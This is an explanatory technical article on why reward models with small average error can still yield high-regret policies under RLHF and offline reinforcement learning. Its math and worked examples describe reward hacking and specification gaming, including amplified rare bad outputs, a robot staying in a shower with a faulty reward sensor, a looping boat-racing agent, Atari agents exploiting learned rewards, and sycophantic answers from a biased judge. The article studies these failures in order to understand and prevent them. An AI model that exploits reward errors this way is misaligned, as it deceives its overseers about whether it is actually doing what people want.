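# Why an accurate reward model can still produce a high-regret policy

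## What do error and regret measure in reward learning?

Reward learning is a way of training AI systems toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Helpfulness is one such goal, because no program can score the helpfulness of an answer as certainly as it can check whether a chess player has won. Developers therefore collect human judgments of examples, fit a *reward model* to those judgments, and train a second system, the *policy*, to produce what the reward model scores highly. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before it was applied to text, Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train Atari players and simulated robots from human comparisons of short stretches of behavior. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this case.

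A reward model's error is the average distance between its scores and the true ones on examples like those in its training data. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy would. A small error leads to a small regret under some conditions but not always, because error is an average over the data, while regret depends on what the trained policy does.

### Fitting a reward model and optimizing against it

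*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the example answers produced a first policy. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings from a dataset of 33,000 prompts. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the policy so that its responses would earn higher scores from the reward model. This step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so errors in the reward model's scores went into training uncorrected.

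Most of the ranked responses came from the supervised policies, and some came from policies already trained with PPO, so the human labels mainly cover the system's behavior before optimization.

Rankings are only one source of reward models. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) points out that practitioners also optimize against an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers) or an automated benchmark. In each case, they use an easily computed estimate R̂ in place of the *true reward* R, which scores what people want but is hard to obtain. R is something of an idealization. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so a single label is noisy evidence about R.

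### Policies, occupancy and return

The standard model of sequential decisions is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. The *horizon* H is the number of decisions in an episode. The *return* J(π) is the average total reward that the policy collects in an episode.

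How often a policy visits each state and action is its *occupancy measure*, written d^π. With s_h and a_h for the state and action at step h,

d^π(s, a) = (1/H) · Σ_h P(s_h = s, a_h = a | π)

These frequencies add up to one, and the return is H times the average reward under them:

J(π) = H · Σ_{s,a} d^π(s, a) · R(s, a)

Conventions differ slightly between papers. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) omits the factor 1/H, while *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses infinitely long episodes and gives later steps less weight. In every version, the policy affects the return only through its occupancy measure.

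Suppose a delivery robot makes two decisions. At the entrance it chooses the corridor with probability 0.9 and the stairwell with probability 0.1, and then it makes a second decision wherever it has arrived. Its occupancy, the expected share of its decisions made in each place, is 0.5 for the entrance, 0.45 for the corridor and 0.05 for the stairwell. If it instead chooses the stairwell with probability 0.9, the stairwell's occupancy rises to 0.45 and rewards there count nine times as much toward the return, even though the robot's rule for acting in the stairwell hasn't changed.

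When H = 1, the process has no transitions and becomes a *contextual bandit*. The state is a prompt x, the action is a complete response y, and the episode ends once the response has received its reward. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in this kind of environment. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, but here the reward is given for the finished text, so the whole response can be treated as one action. If ρ(x) is the frequency of each prompt, the occupancy measure simplifies to d^π(x, y) = ρ(x)·π(y|x). The policy can change only π(y|x), because users choose the prompts. Over longer horizons, as with the robot, a policy also changes which states it will face.

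### Two kinds of error, and regret

Let D be the *data distribution*, the distribution from which the reward model's training and test examples come. The *expected error* of R̂ is its average gap from the true reward on such examples:

expected error = E_{(x,y)∼D} |R̂(x, y) − R(x, y)|

Many papers square the gap before averaging, but the result still depends on D. The *worst-case error* is the largest value of |R̂(x, y) − R(x, y)| over all inputs, however rare. A reward model that is exact on 99 percent of D and off by 1 on the remaining 1 percent has an expected error of 0.01 and a worst-case error of at least 1.

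Expected error is easy to measure. The average error over fresh examples from D is likely to be close to the true average, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the likely difference. Jiang and Xie (2025) consider this fact under-appreciated in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. If gaps lie between 0 and 1 and the true reward of each test example is known, 10,000 examples are enough to estimate the expected error to within about 0.014 with 95 percent confidence, regardless of the number of possible inputs. Sampling gives no comparable guarantee about worst-case error. A response that turns up once in a million draws from D has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in that test set, and the gap on it could be of any size.

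*Regret* concerns the policy. If π* is the policy with the highest true return and π̂ is the policy that training produced, then

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂)

Both returns in the definition of regret use the true reward R, and neither R̂ nor D appears in it. D affects regret only by shaping the reward model, which affects regret only by determining which policy training produces. Rashidinejad and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues call regret "sub-optimality".

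A small worst-case error guarantees a small regret. Suppose |R̂ − R| never exceeds δ and π̂ maximizes return under R̂. An episode has H steps, so replacing R with R̂ changes any policy's return by at most Hδ. The true return of π* is therefore at most Hδ above its return under R̂. Under R̂, the return of π* is no higher than that of π̂, and the return of π̂ is at most Hδ above its true return. Regret is therefore at most 2Hδ.

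The same proof fails if δ is only the expected error. The proof uses the average gap under d^{π*} and d^{π̂}, and a limit on the average gap under D only weakly constrains these, because neither policy need visit inputs in the same proportions as D. A bound on the worst-case error avoids this problem because it covers every input, but that also means nobody can verify it by sampling when the inputs are all possible texts.

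### What comparisons reveal about a reward

People find it hard to give an answer a consistent score out of ten and easier to say which of two answers is better. The usual link between such choices and a numerical reward is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that a labeler who sees responses y₁ and y₂ to prompt x prefers the first with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp R(x, y₁) / (exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂))

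This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 percent. Inverting the formula gives R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of preferring y₁. To fit R̂, developers search for the reward function that makes the labelers' recorded choices most probable. Labelers can also rank several responses at once, and Ouyang and colleagues extracted every pair from each ranking, so a ranking of four responses gave 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36.

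Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. If the true rewards of two responses are 3 and 1, scores of 103 and 101 predict the same choices. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, so the shift can differ for each prompt x, and R(x, y) + c(x) fits the data exactly as well as R(x, y) for any function c. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that two reward functions that differ only by such a shift imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. The optimal policy stays the same because the shift adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt.

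The shift does matter when measuring error. In the example above, R̂ and R differ by 100 on both answers, yet R̂ has captured everything the policy needs. Any statement about the error of a reward model trained on comparisons must therefore either assume a convention that removes the shift or refer to differences between responses to the same prompt. To remove the shift, Zhu and colleagues constrain the reward's parameters. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a fixed "calibration policy" in its analysis, and the choice of this policy does not affect the optimal policy. The InstructGPT team used a cruder method, adding one constant to all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

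### The KL penalty and the policy it produces

With R̂ in hand, the second stage could simply search for the response with the highest score. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy* π_ref, the model from which optimization starts. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which for a given prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

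The fraction inside the logarithm is a *density ratio*: how many times likelier a response is under the new policy than under the old one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite when the new policy produces something that the old one never would. The training objective is then to maximize, averaged over prompts,

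E_{y∼π}[R̂(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

β sets the strength of the optimization, and Dandapanthula and colleagues call it the optimization pressure. A large β means a weak penalty. Rafailov and colleagues and many others instead write β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of the β used here.

The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(βR̂(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A shorter way to write it is π ∝ π_ref·exp(βR̂). To see why it is the maximum, call this policy π_β and substitute it into the objective. After rearrangement the objective equals (1/β)·log Z(x) − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π = π_β. Real training runs stop somewhere short of this optimum, and Dandapanthula and colleagues describe the formula as a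 simplifying assumption about what post-training yields.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. The formula multiplies the odds of B against A, which start at 1 to 9, by e^β. The probability of B is 0.23 at β = 1, 0.45 at β = 2, and 0.94 at β = 5. Scores of 7 and 8 would give the same figures, since the extra 7 cancels in Z(x). A third response that the reference policy never produces would stay at probability zero whatever its score. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) explains that KL-regularized training "reweights responses already supported by the base AI". The probability of any other response, however small, can grow, and the growth depends only on the response's score relative to the others. The formula doesn't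 take into account how many human judgments, if any, support that score.

The penalty can cause regret even when the reward model is exactly right. If B's true reward in this example is 1 and A's is 0, as the reward model predicts, the best policy always answers B and earns 1. The policy at β = 2 earns 0.45, so its regret is 0.55. At β = 5 the regret falls to 0.06. Dandapanthula and colleagues remove the part of regret due to the penalty by counting the penalty in both policies' returns, so their regret bounds are not directly comparable with bounds on J(π*) − J(π̂).

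Developers accept the KL penalty despite its drawback because, according to Rafailov and colleagues, it is meant to keep the policy from straying too far from the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, and to keep the responses varied. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty is too weak to keep the policy close enough to that distribution.

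### The same problem in offline reinforcement learning

*Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy from a fixed dataset, without trying out new actions. In a typical medical case, a hospital has records of what physicians did and how patients fared. It wants a better treatment policy but cannot let a half-trained program experiment on patients, so it must use the records to estimate what would have happened if the physicians had chosen differently. Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call such questions counterfactual queries and attribute the main difficulty to distribution shift. A model learns under one distribution but must perform under another, partly because the new policy visits different states and partly because training selects whatever the model rates highest. Jiang and Xie explain that held-out records are not enough to evaluate the new policy,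 as they would be in ordinary prediction, because a different policy collected them.

RLHF with a fixed set of comparisons has the same structure. The reference policy corresponds to the physicians, the responses that labelers compared to the records, and the optimized policy to the untried treatment. Zhu and colleagues note that offline reinforcement learning usually observes numerical rewards, whereas RLHF observes only which response won. The theory still applies, and its most important concept for judging whether data suffice is *coverage*, the degree to which the data distribution gives weight to what a policy visits. (Theorists usually express coverage through a concentrability coefficient, the largest density ratio between a policy and the data.) *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes coverage with a fixed dataset as "inherited, not constructed", whereas a learner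 that can act in the world can improve its coverage by collecting data where it has little.

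## How can an accurate reward model produce a bad policy?

Optimizing a policy against a fixed reward model R̂ can produce high regret even when R̂ has a small expected error under the data distribution D, because optimization changes how often each output appears. An output too rare in D to affect the average error can make up most of what the optimized policy produces.

### Regret depends on errors where the policies go

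The proof that a worst-case error of δ limits regret to 2Hδ also works with average errors. Let Ĵ(π) be the return of policy π under R̂. The regret then splits into three differences:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

As before, the middle bracket is zero or negative if π̂ is optimal for R̂. Each outer bracket equals H times an average gap over one policy's visits:

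regret ≤ H · E_{d^{π*}}[R − R̂] + H · E_{d^{π̂}}[R̂ − R]

Replacing both gaps with their absolute values gives a looser bound. Regret is then at most H times the sum of two average absolute errors, one over the best policy's visits and one over the learned policy's visits, and neither average is over D. The signed bound is more informative because it shows that only underestimates on the best policy's visits and overestimates on the learned policy's visits raise the bound.

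With a KL penalty, the middle bracket can be positive. In the one-step case it is at most KL(π* ‖ π_ref)/β, a bound that shrinks as the optimization pressure β grows.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a more general version for algorithms that estimate long-run values as well as immediate rewards. It calls the contribution from the best policy's visits "intrinsic uncertainty" and the contribution from the learned policy's visits "spurious correlation".

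### A model with rare bad outputs

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a case small enough to calculate by hand. A single prompt has one good output and K bad ones. The reference policy produces the good output with probability 1 − ε and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the bad ones. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad output. The reward model correctly scores the good output at 0 but scores each bad output at +γ. D is the reference policy's own output.

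The error on each bad output is 1 + γ, so the mean squared error under D is ε(1 + γ)². With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, this is 0.0225. The average absolute error is 0.015, and the reward model scores 99% of samples exactly right.

Under the formula π ∝ π_ref·exp(βR̂), optimization multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^{βγ}:

π(bad) / π(good) = ε/(1 − ε) · e^{βγ}

| Pressure β | Share of bad outputs | Average score under R̂ | Average true reward |
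|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| 9.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.47 | −0.95 |
| 20 | 0.996 | 0.498 | −0.996 |

The best policy always gives the good output and earns 0, so the regret equals the fraction of the learned policy's outputs that are bad. At β = 20, the average absolute error under the learned policy is 1.49, about a hundred times the error under D, even though the reward model's scores haven't changed. In the decomposition, the best policy's visits contribute 0, the learned policy's visits contribute 1.49, and the middle bracket subtracts 0.50. The number of possible bad outputs, K, doesn't affect these figures, but it affects how many labels it would take to repair the reward model.

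Making the bad outputs rarer raises the pressure β needed for them to dominate the policy's output, but doesn't prevent it. They reach half of the output at β = (1/γ)·log((1 − ε)/ε). With γ = 0.5, this happens at β = 18.4 for ε = 0.0001, where the mean squared error is 0.000225, and at β = 27.6 for ε = 0.000001, where the error is 0.00000225. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.000001 cuts the error ten-thousandfold but only triples the pressure needed. A larger overestimate lowers that pressure. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 2, the bad outputs reach half at β = 2.3.

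Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested this amplification on a language model, Qwen3.8-27B. The model answered trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, choosing between that answer and the correct one. The judge was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. Before optimization, the model gave the wrong answer 3.1 percent of the time. Applying the formula for π to the answer probabilities with β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7 percent. The researchers deliberately biased the judge and calculated the optimized policy instead of training one, so the test shows how strongly optimization can amplify such an error, but not how often ordinary reward models contain one.

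True reward falls from the start in the model with rare bad outputs, but not in an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). The example has three outputs with reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and they depend partly on a spurious feature that is strongest in the rare output. Under the reference policy, the scores have a correlation of 0.88 with the true rewards.

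With these numbers in the formula for π, optimization at first mostly moves probability from the mediocre output to the best one, because their scores differ by 0.14. Average true reward rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 near β = 30, so a developer who checked the policy there would conclude that the reward model worked. The rare output scores only 0.02 above the best one, so its probability catches up much more slowly. At β = 160 the two are equally likely and average true reward has fallen to 0.65. It approaches 0.4 as β increases further.

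### Moving to rare inputs and selecting overestimated ones

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how optimization moves probability to outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data and concentrates it where the reward model's error is large and positive. These two effects usually happen together, but either can happen alone.

Suppose a developer asks a model to answer in a language that seldom appears in the comparisons. The policy now produces rare outputs, and R̂ may be badly wrong about them. But the developer didn't choose the language for its scores, so there is no particular reason for the errors to be overestimates. If overestimates and underestimates are balanced, they largely cancel in the average of R̂ − R.

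Selection can also occur when every option is equally well covered. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem with one state and one decision, in which each action's score is the average of its noisy observed rewards. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and action a has N(a) observations, the error in its score has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√N(a). If 1,000 actions each have a true reward of 0 and 100 observations, the highest score averages about 0.32, even though no individual score is biased. This happens because optimization picks the action with the highest score, which in this example is the one with the largest positive error.

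This is why Jin and colleagues treat the two policies' visits differently. The best policy π* depends only on the problem, so unbiased errors average out over its visits. The learned policy π̂ depends on the same data as the errors, and it tends to go where the errors are positive.

Choosing the highest-scoring action works even worse when some actions are rarely observed. If one of the 1,000 actions has a single observation, its score has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1. That action then has the highest score more than a third of the time, and when it does, its score is on average about 1 too high.

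No choice of action causes regret there, because all the actions are equally good. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example where the wrong choice loses nearly all the available reward. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset contains 10,000 trials of it. Another 999 actions give a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, and the dataset contains one trial of each. About ten of these poor actions will have given a reward on their only trial, so their estimated reward is exactly 1, while the good action's estimate is about 0.99. The chance that none of the 999 gave a reward is roughly 4 in 100,000. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore almost always leads to a regret of 0.98. Yet the average error of the estimates, weighted by how often each action appears in the dataset,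 is only about 0.0025.

Selection does not always make a policy worse than it was before optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a score equal to the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If the true reward has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, outputs that score 1 above average have a true reward that is, on average, only 0.8 above average. True reward therefore rises with the score, but by less. In the paper's experiments, the reward that stood in for the true one rose and then fell as optimization increased, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation. In the model with rare bad outputs, the errors depend strongly on the true reward because they all fall on the worst outputs.

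*Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses both patterns as forms of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. *Regressional Goodhart* is the shortfall that occurs because the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. *Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization reaches inputs where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. The paper compares the two to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply. In the table above, the share of bad outputs rises from 11 percent to 95 percent between β = 5 and β = 15.

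Overestimates can come from regularization as well as from noise. Regularization pulls a model's estimates toward simpler patterns. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a very rare treatment has too few records to counteract this pull. The resulting estimate is biased, but its stability can make it look trustworthy. Because the treatment is rare, the mean squared error on historical data stays very low, and the optimizer can still exploit the bias.

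The paper adds that the rare feature may belong to the person instead of the treatment, such as a refugee's country of origin. The equivalent for a language model is a rare prompt. A mistake on one rare prompt adds little to average regret, since the policy cannot make the prompt more common. Average regret is large only if many prompts each have an overestimated response.

### Reaching a state and staying there

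Over many steps, a policy can make a rare situation common by returning to it and collecting the mistaken reward each time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

In a similar case, suppose an episode has 100 steps and the robot starts in the kitchen. Each step of kitchen work has a true reward of 0.9, which the reward model predicts correctly. Each step in the shower has a true reward of 0 and a predicted reward of 1. In the data the robot spends one step in a thousand in the shower, so the expected error is 0.001.

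The policy with the highest predicted return goes to the shower after the first step and stays for the other 99, which raises the shower's occupancy from 0.001 to 0.99. The policy's true return is 0.9, while a robot that kept working would have earned 90, so the regret is 89.1. A slightly smaller overestimate, with a predicted reward of 0.91 in the shower, would lead to the same policy. If the robot had to leave the shower after every step, the policy with the highest predicted return would alternate between the two rooms, and the regret would be 45.

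Everitt and colleagues prove that a few false rewards can be enough for nearly maximal regret. In the environments they construct, the agent can reach any of n states and stay there, and the reward signal is false in at most two of them. In the worst such environment, an agent that maximizes the observed reward loses an average of 1 − 1/n per step over a long run, when the highest possible reward per step is 1. With 100 states, the loss is 0.99. The theorem concerns errors in the environment's reward signal, but a trained reward model with the same errors would lead to the same policy. Everitt and colleagues also cite a boat-racing game in which an agent circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for reward and losing every race.

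In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) observed agents exploiting learned rewards. They trained reward models for nine games on comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. In most experiments, a program chose the preferred clip using the real game score, which ruled out human misjudgment. They then froze a reward model from a successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score plunged.

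The reward models fit their training data well, and in most games the learned reward tracked the true score reasonably closely. The three games with failures were the three that the researchers had included because they are hard to explore. The new agents may therefore have reached situations that the comparisons didn't cover, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Persistent failures of this kind appeared only when labeling had stopped.

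Human annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, which created "reward pits" that kept agents repeating fruitless behavior. The fault was in the labels, so it could have occurred even in situations that the data covered well.

### When the failure does not occur

Underestimating the reward of rare outputs does not make optimization favor them. Suppose the reward model in the example with ε = 0.01 scored the bad outputs at −2.5 instead of +0.5. The error would still be 1.5 on one percent of outputs, so the mean squared error would remain 0.0225. But optimization would make the bad outputs rarer, and at β = 1 they would already be less than 0.1 percent of the policy's output.

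Some overestimates are also harmless. If the bad outputs scored −0.2, their scores would be 0.8 too high but still below the good output's score of 0, so optimization would still reduce their share. An overestimate does harm only when it raises an output's score above that of a better output.

Buckman and colleagues prove a bound that makes the asymmetry explicit. For any comparison policy π,

regret ≤ [J(π*) − J(π)] + [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + max_{π′} [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)]

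We can choose the comparison policy π to make the bound as small as possible, so one good policy that R̂ doesn't seriously underestimate is enough to keep the terms containing π small. The maximum is over all policies, so one large overestimate can make it large. If R̂ overestimates no policy, the maximum is at most zero and can be dropped from the bound.

Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting a large constant from every policy's estimated value would remove all overestimates without changing which policy is chosen. A correction can improve the policy only if it lowers some estimates more than others.

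Underestimating the best outputs also causes regret. Suppose the rare outputs have a true reward of 1 and a score of −0.5, while the common output has a true reward and score of 0. The mean squared error is again 0.0225. Optimization drives the probability of the rare outputs toward 0, and regret approaches 1, as it did when the rare outputs were bad and overestimated. If the reference policy could also produce an output with a true reward of 0.9 and a correct score, strong optimization would concentrate on it, and regret would approach 0.1.

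The effects of the two kinds of error differ more when we compare the learned policy with the reference policy. Underestimating the rare good outputs lowers average true reward only from 0.01 to 0, because the reference policy seldom produced them. Overestimating the rare bad outputs lowers it from −0.01 to almost −1.

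## Does more data from the same source remove the problem?

Many of a reward model's mistakes come from having too few labels, and a developer can respond by drawing more from the same data distribution D. If a problem has finitely many actions, D sometimes produces each of them, and the reward model can represent the true reward, then more data eventually brings regret to zero. But no single dataset size is large enough for every such problem, because the size a problem needs depends on how rarely D produces the actions that matter.

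### Losing to an action observed once

Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a bandit in which the best action always pays 1/2 and makes up most of the dataset D. Each of the other actions pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, and rarely appears in D. As in the example from Buckman and colleagues, choosing the action with the highest observed average can select an inferior action that happened to pay 1 on its only trial. If ten inferior actions have one observation each, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one looks better than the best action, and choosing it loses 1/4 in expected reward.

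More observations of the best action don't help, because its average is already exactly right. With 20 observations of each inferior action, the chance that at least one of the ten has an observed average above 1/2 falls to about 4 percent. If those ten actions together make up 1 percent of D, collecting that many takes about 20,000 observations in total.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that this failure can occur at any dataset size N of at least 500. For every such N and every ε below 0.3, there is a bandit on which the rule's expected regret is at least ε, even though the best action's probability under D is at least 1/1.1, or about 91 percent.

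The proof uses a bandit with N³ actions, because regret in the bandit with rewards of 1/2 and 1/4 never exceeds 1/4, which is too small to prove this. In one version, the best action always gives a reward of 2/3, while every other action gives 0.7 or 0 with equal probability, averaging 0.35. For N = 500, there are 125 million actions. About 45 of the 500 observations fall on inferior actions, almost certainly a different one each time. Each of these observations has an even chance of being 0.7, which is higher than 2/3, so the rule is nearly certain to choose an inferior action, with regret of about 0.32.

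The estimates are still accurate on average. The best action's estimate is exact, and unobserved actions get an estimate of 0, which is 0.35 too low. Inferior actions make up only 9 percent of D, so the expected error is about 0.03.

### A reward model that converges while its policy fails

A bandit algorithm learns about each action separately, whereas a reward model generalizes from one response to another. Zhu and colleagues show that generalization doesn't rule out the failure. They study rewards of the form θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of d known features of the prompt and response, and θ is a list of weights. For a language model, φ could be the network without its last layer. They assume the true reward has this form with weights θ*, and compute the estimate θ̂ by *maximum likelihood*, the method described earlier for fitting R̂ to comparisons.

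To measure the error of θ̂, they use a norm weighted by the data. If z_i is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, then

Σ_D = (1/n) · Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ

‖v‖_{Σ_D} = √(vᵀ Σ_D v) = √( (1/n) · Σ_i (v·z_i)² )

For v = θ̂ − θ*, v·z_i is the error in the predicted reward difference for comparison i. The norm of v is therefore the root-mean-square error over the comparisons in the dataset. Error in a direction orthogonal to every z_i does not change the norm.

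Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ_D} ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

The constant C depends on how far apart rewards can be, because labelers who almost always prefer the same response reveal little about the size of the difference in reward. The number of possible responses doesn't appear in the bound. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. It shrinks at this rate because moving the weights away from θ* worsens the fit by at least a constant times the squared distance, while label noise can improve the apparent fit by at most about √(d/n) times the distance. Beyond a distance of about √(d/n), the noise can no longer make up for the worse fit.

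Yet for every n above 1, there is a problem on which the greedy policy has an expected regret of at least 0.1. (A greedy policy maximizes the fitted reward with no allowance for uncertainty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) also uses the word when there is a KL penalty.) The problem has one prompt, four actions and true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is always 0, and its weight is included only because the model requires the weights to add up to zero.

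| Action | Features | True reward | Learned score if a₂ beats a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining one is between a₂ and a₃, which differ only in the first. Although a₃ is better by 1, a labeler who follows the Bradley–Terry model chooses a₂ with probability 0.27. In that case, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive and as large as the model's limit on weights permits, because no other comparison depends on that weight. The last column of the table gives the resulting scores when n is large. The greedy policy then chooses a₁ instead of a₄ and loses 1, so its expected regret is about 0.27.

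The two results are consistent because Σ_D multiplies the squared error in the first weight by only 1/n. The learned weight is 1.36 and the true one is −1, and this error of 2.36 doesn't shrink as n grows. It contributes 2.36/√n to the norm, which is 0.024 for 10,000 comparisons. The average improves because the one badly predicted comparison makes up a smaller share of the dataset as n grows. But a₁ and a₄ differ only in the first feature, so the policy's choice between them depends only on the first weight, which more data doesn't improve.

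In both constructions, the data contain enough information about the best action, but a few lucky labels can make inferior actions look better. Both papers show that pessimistic versions of their methods, which penalize poorly tested actions, avoid this failure.

### The bad problem changes with the dataset

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every N there is a problem with high regret. Their proof adds actions as N grows, so it does not show that regret stays high on any single problem. Zhu and colleagues word their theorem more strongly, stating that a single four-action bandit with a single sampling distribution gives high regret for every n above 1. But their proof keeps only the actions and rewards fixed, and changes the mix of comparisons with n. The dataset contains just one comparison of a₂ with a₃ however large n becomes, so the share of such comparisons falls as 1/n.

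Drawing more labels from the same source does not change the share of comparisons that are between a₂ and a₃. Suppose that share is one in 500. The greedy policy goes badly wrong only if a₂ wins most of these comparisons. The probability of that is 27 percent with one such comparison, 12 percent with five, 5 percent with 11, 1 percent with 21 and 0.02 percent with 51. Getting 51 of them takes about 25,500 comparisons in total.

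Regret also vanishes on the bandit with 125 million actions if the bandit stays fixed while the data grow, but this takes far more data. With 40 billion observations, choosing the action with the highest average still almost certainly yields an inferior one, but with 70 billion it rarely does. The two proofs rule out a guarantee based only on the number of labels and the best action's share of them, but they don't show that more data is useless.

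### How fast regret falls on a fixed problem

Suppose an action's true reward is Δ below the best action's, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the data contain m observations of each action. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the worse action has the higher average is at most exp(−mΔ²). For Δ = 1/4, this bound is 0.37 at m = 16 and 0.002 at m = 100. Since m grows in proportion to n, regret on a fixed problem falls exponentially as data accumulate, but the exponential rate is proportional to the rarer action's probability under D. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) show that regret decays exponentially when a learner samples every action equally often before making one final choice.

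The worst-case regret over all problems falls more slowly as m grows. A smaller gap Δ makes a mistake more likely but reduces the regret it causes, and the product Δ·exp(−mΔ²) is largest at Δ = 1/√(2m), where it is about 0.43/√m. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, prove a similar guarantee for any finite number of actions. If the number of observations of each action is fixed in advance, the greedy choice has a worst-case regret of at most 1/√(smallest count), up to constant and logarithmic factors. This guarantee doesn't help in the bandit with N³ actions, where most actions have no observations.

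Not every rare action matters, however. Xiao and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the particular problem. With k actions numbered from best to worst, n_j observations of action j, and Δ_i for the gap between action i and the best action, the greedy choice satisfies

regret ≤ min_i [ Δ_i + √((2/n_i)·log(k/δ)) + max_{j>i} √((2/n_j)·log(k/δ)) ] + δ

for any δ between 0 and 1. To make the bound small, we need one good action i such that the data contain many observations of it and of every action worse than it. Actions better than i can be as rare as we like. If the two best actions have rewards of 0.90 and 0.88 and only the best is rare, the greedy choice loses little more than 0.02 once the others have enough observations. A rare bad action is different, because the greedy choice may select it by luck.

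For preference data, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* proves that the regret of choosing the response that the fitted reward ranks highest decays exponentially with the number of comparisons, n, when the comparisons come from the reference policy. The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to a fixed, compact class of candidates (roughly, every candidate is close to one of finitely many) and that each candidate scores its best response above all others by at least a fixed margin. Any candidate that causes regret then fits the comparisons worse than the true reward by at least a fixed amount, and the probability that noise hides this gap falls exponentially with n.

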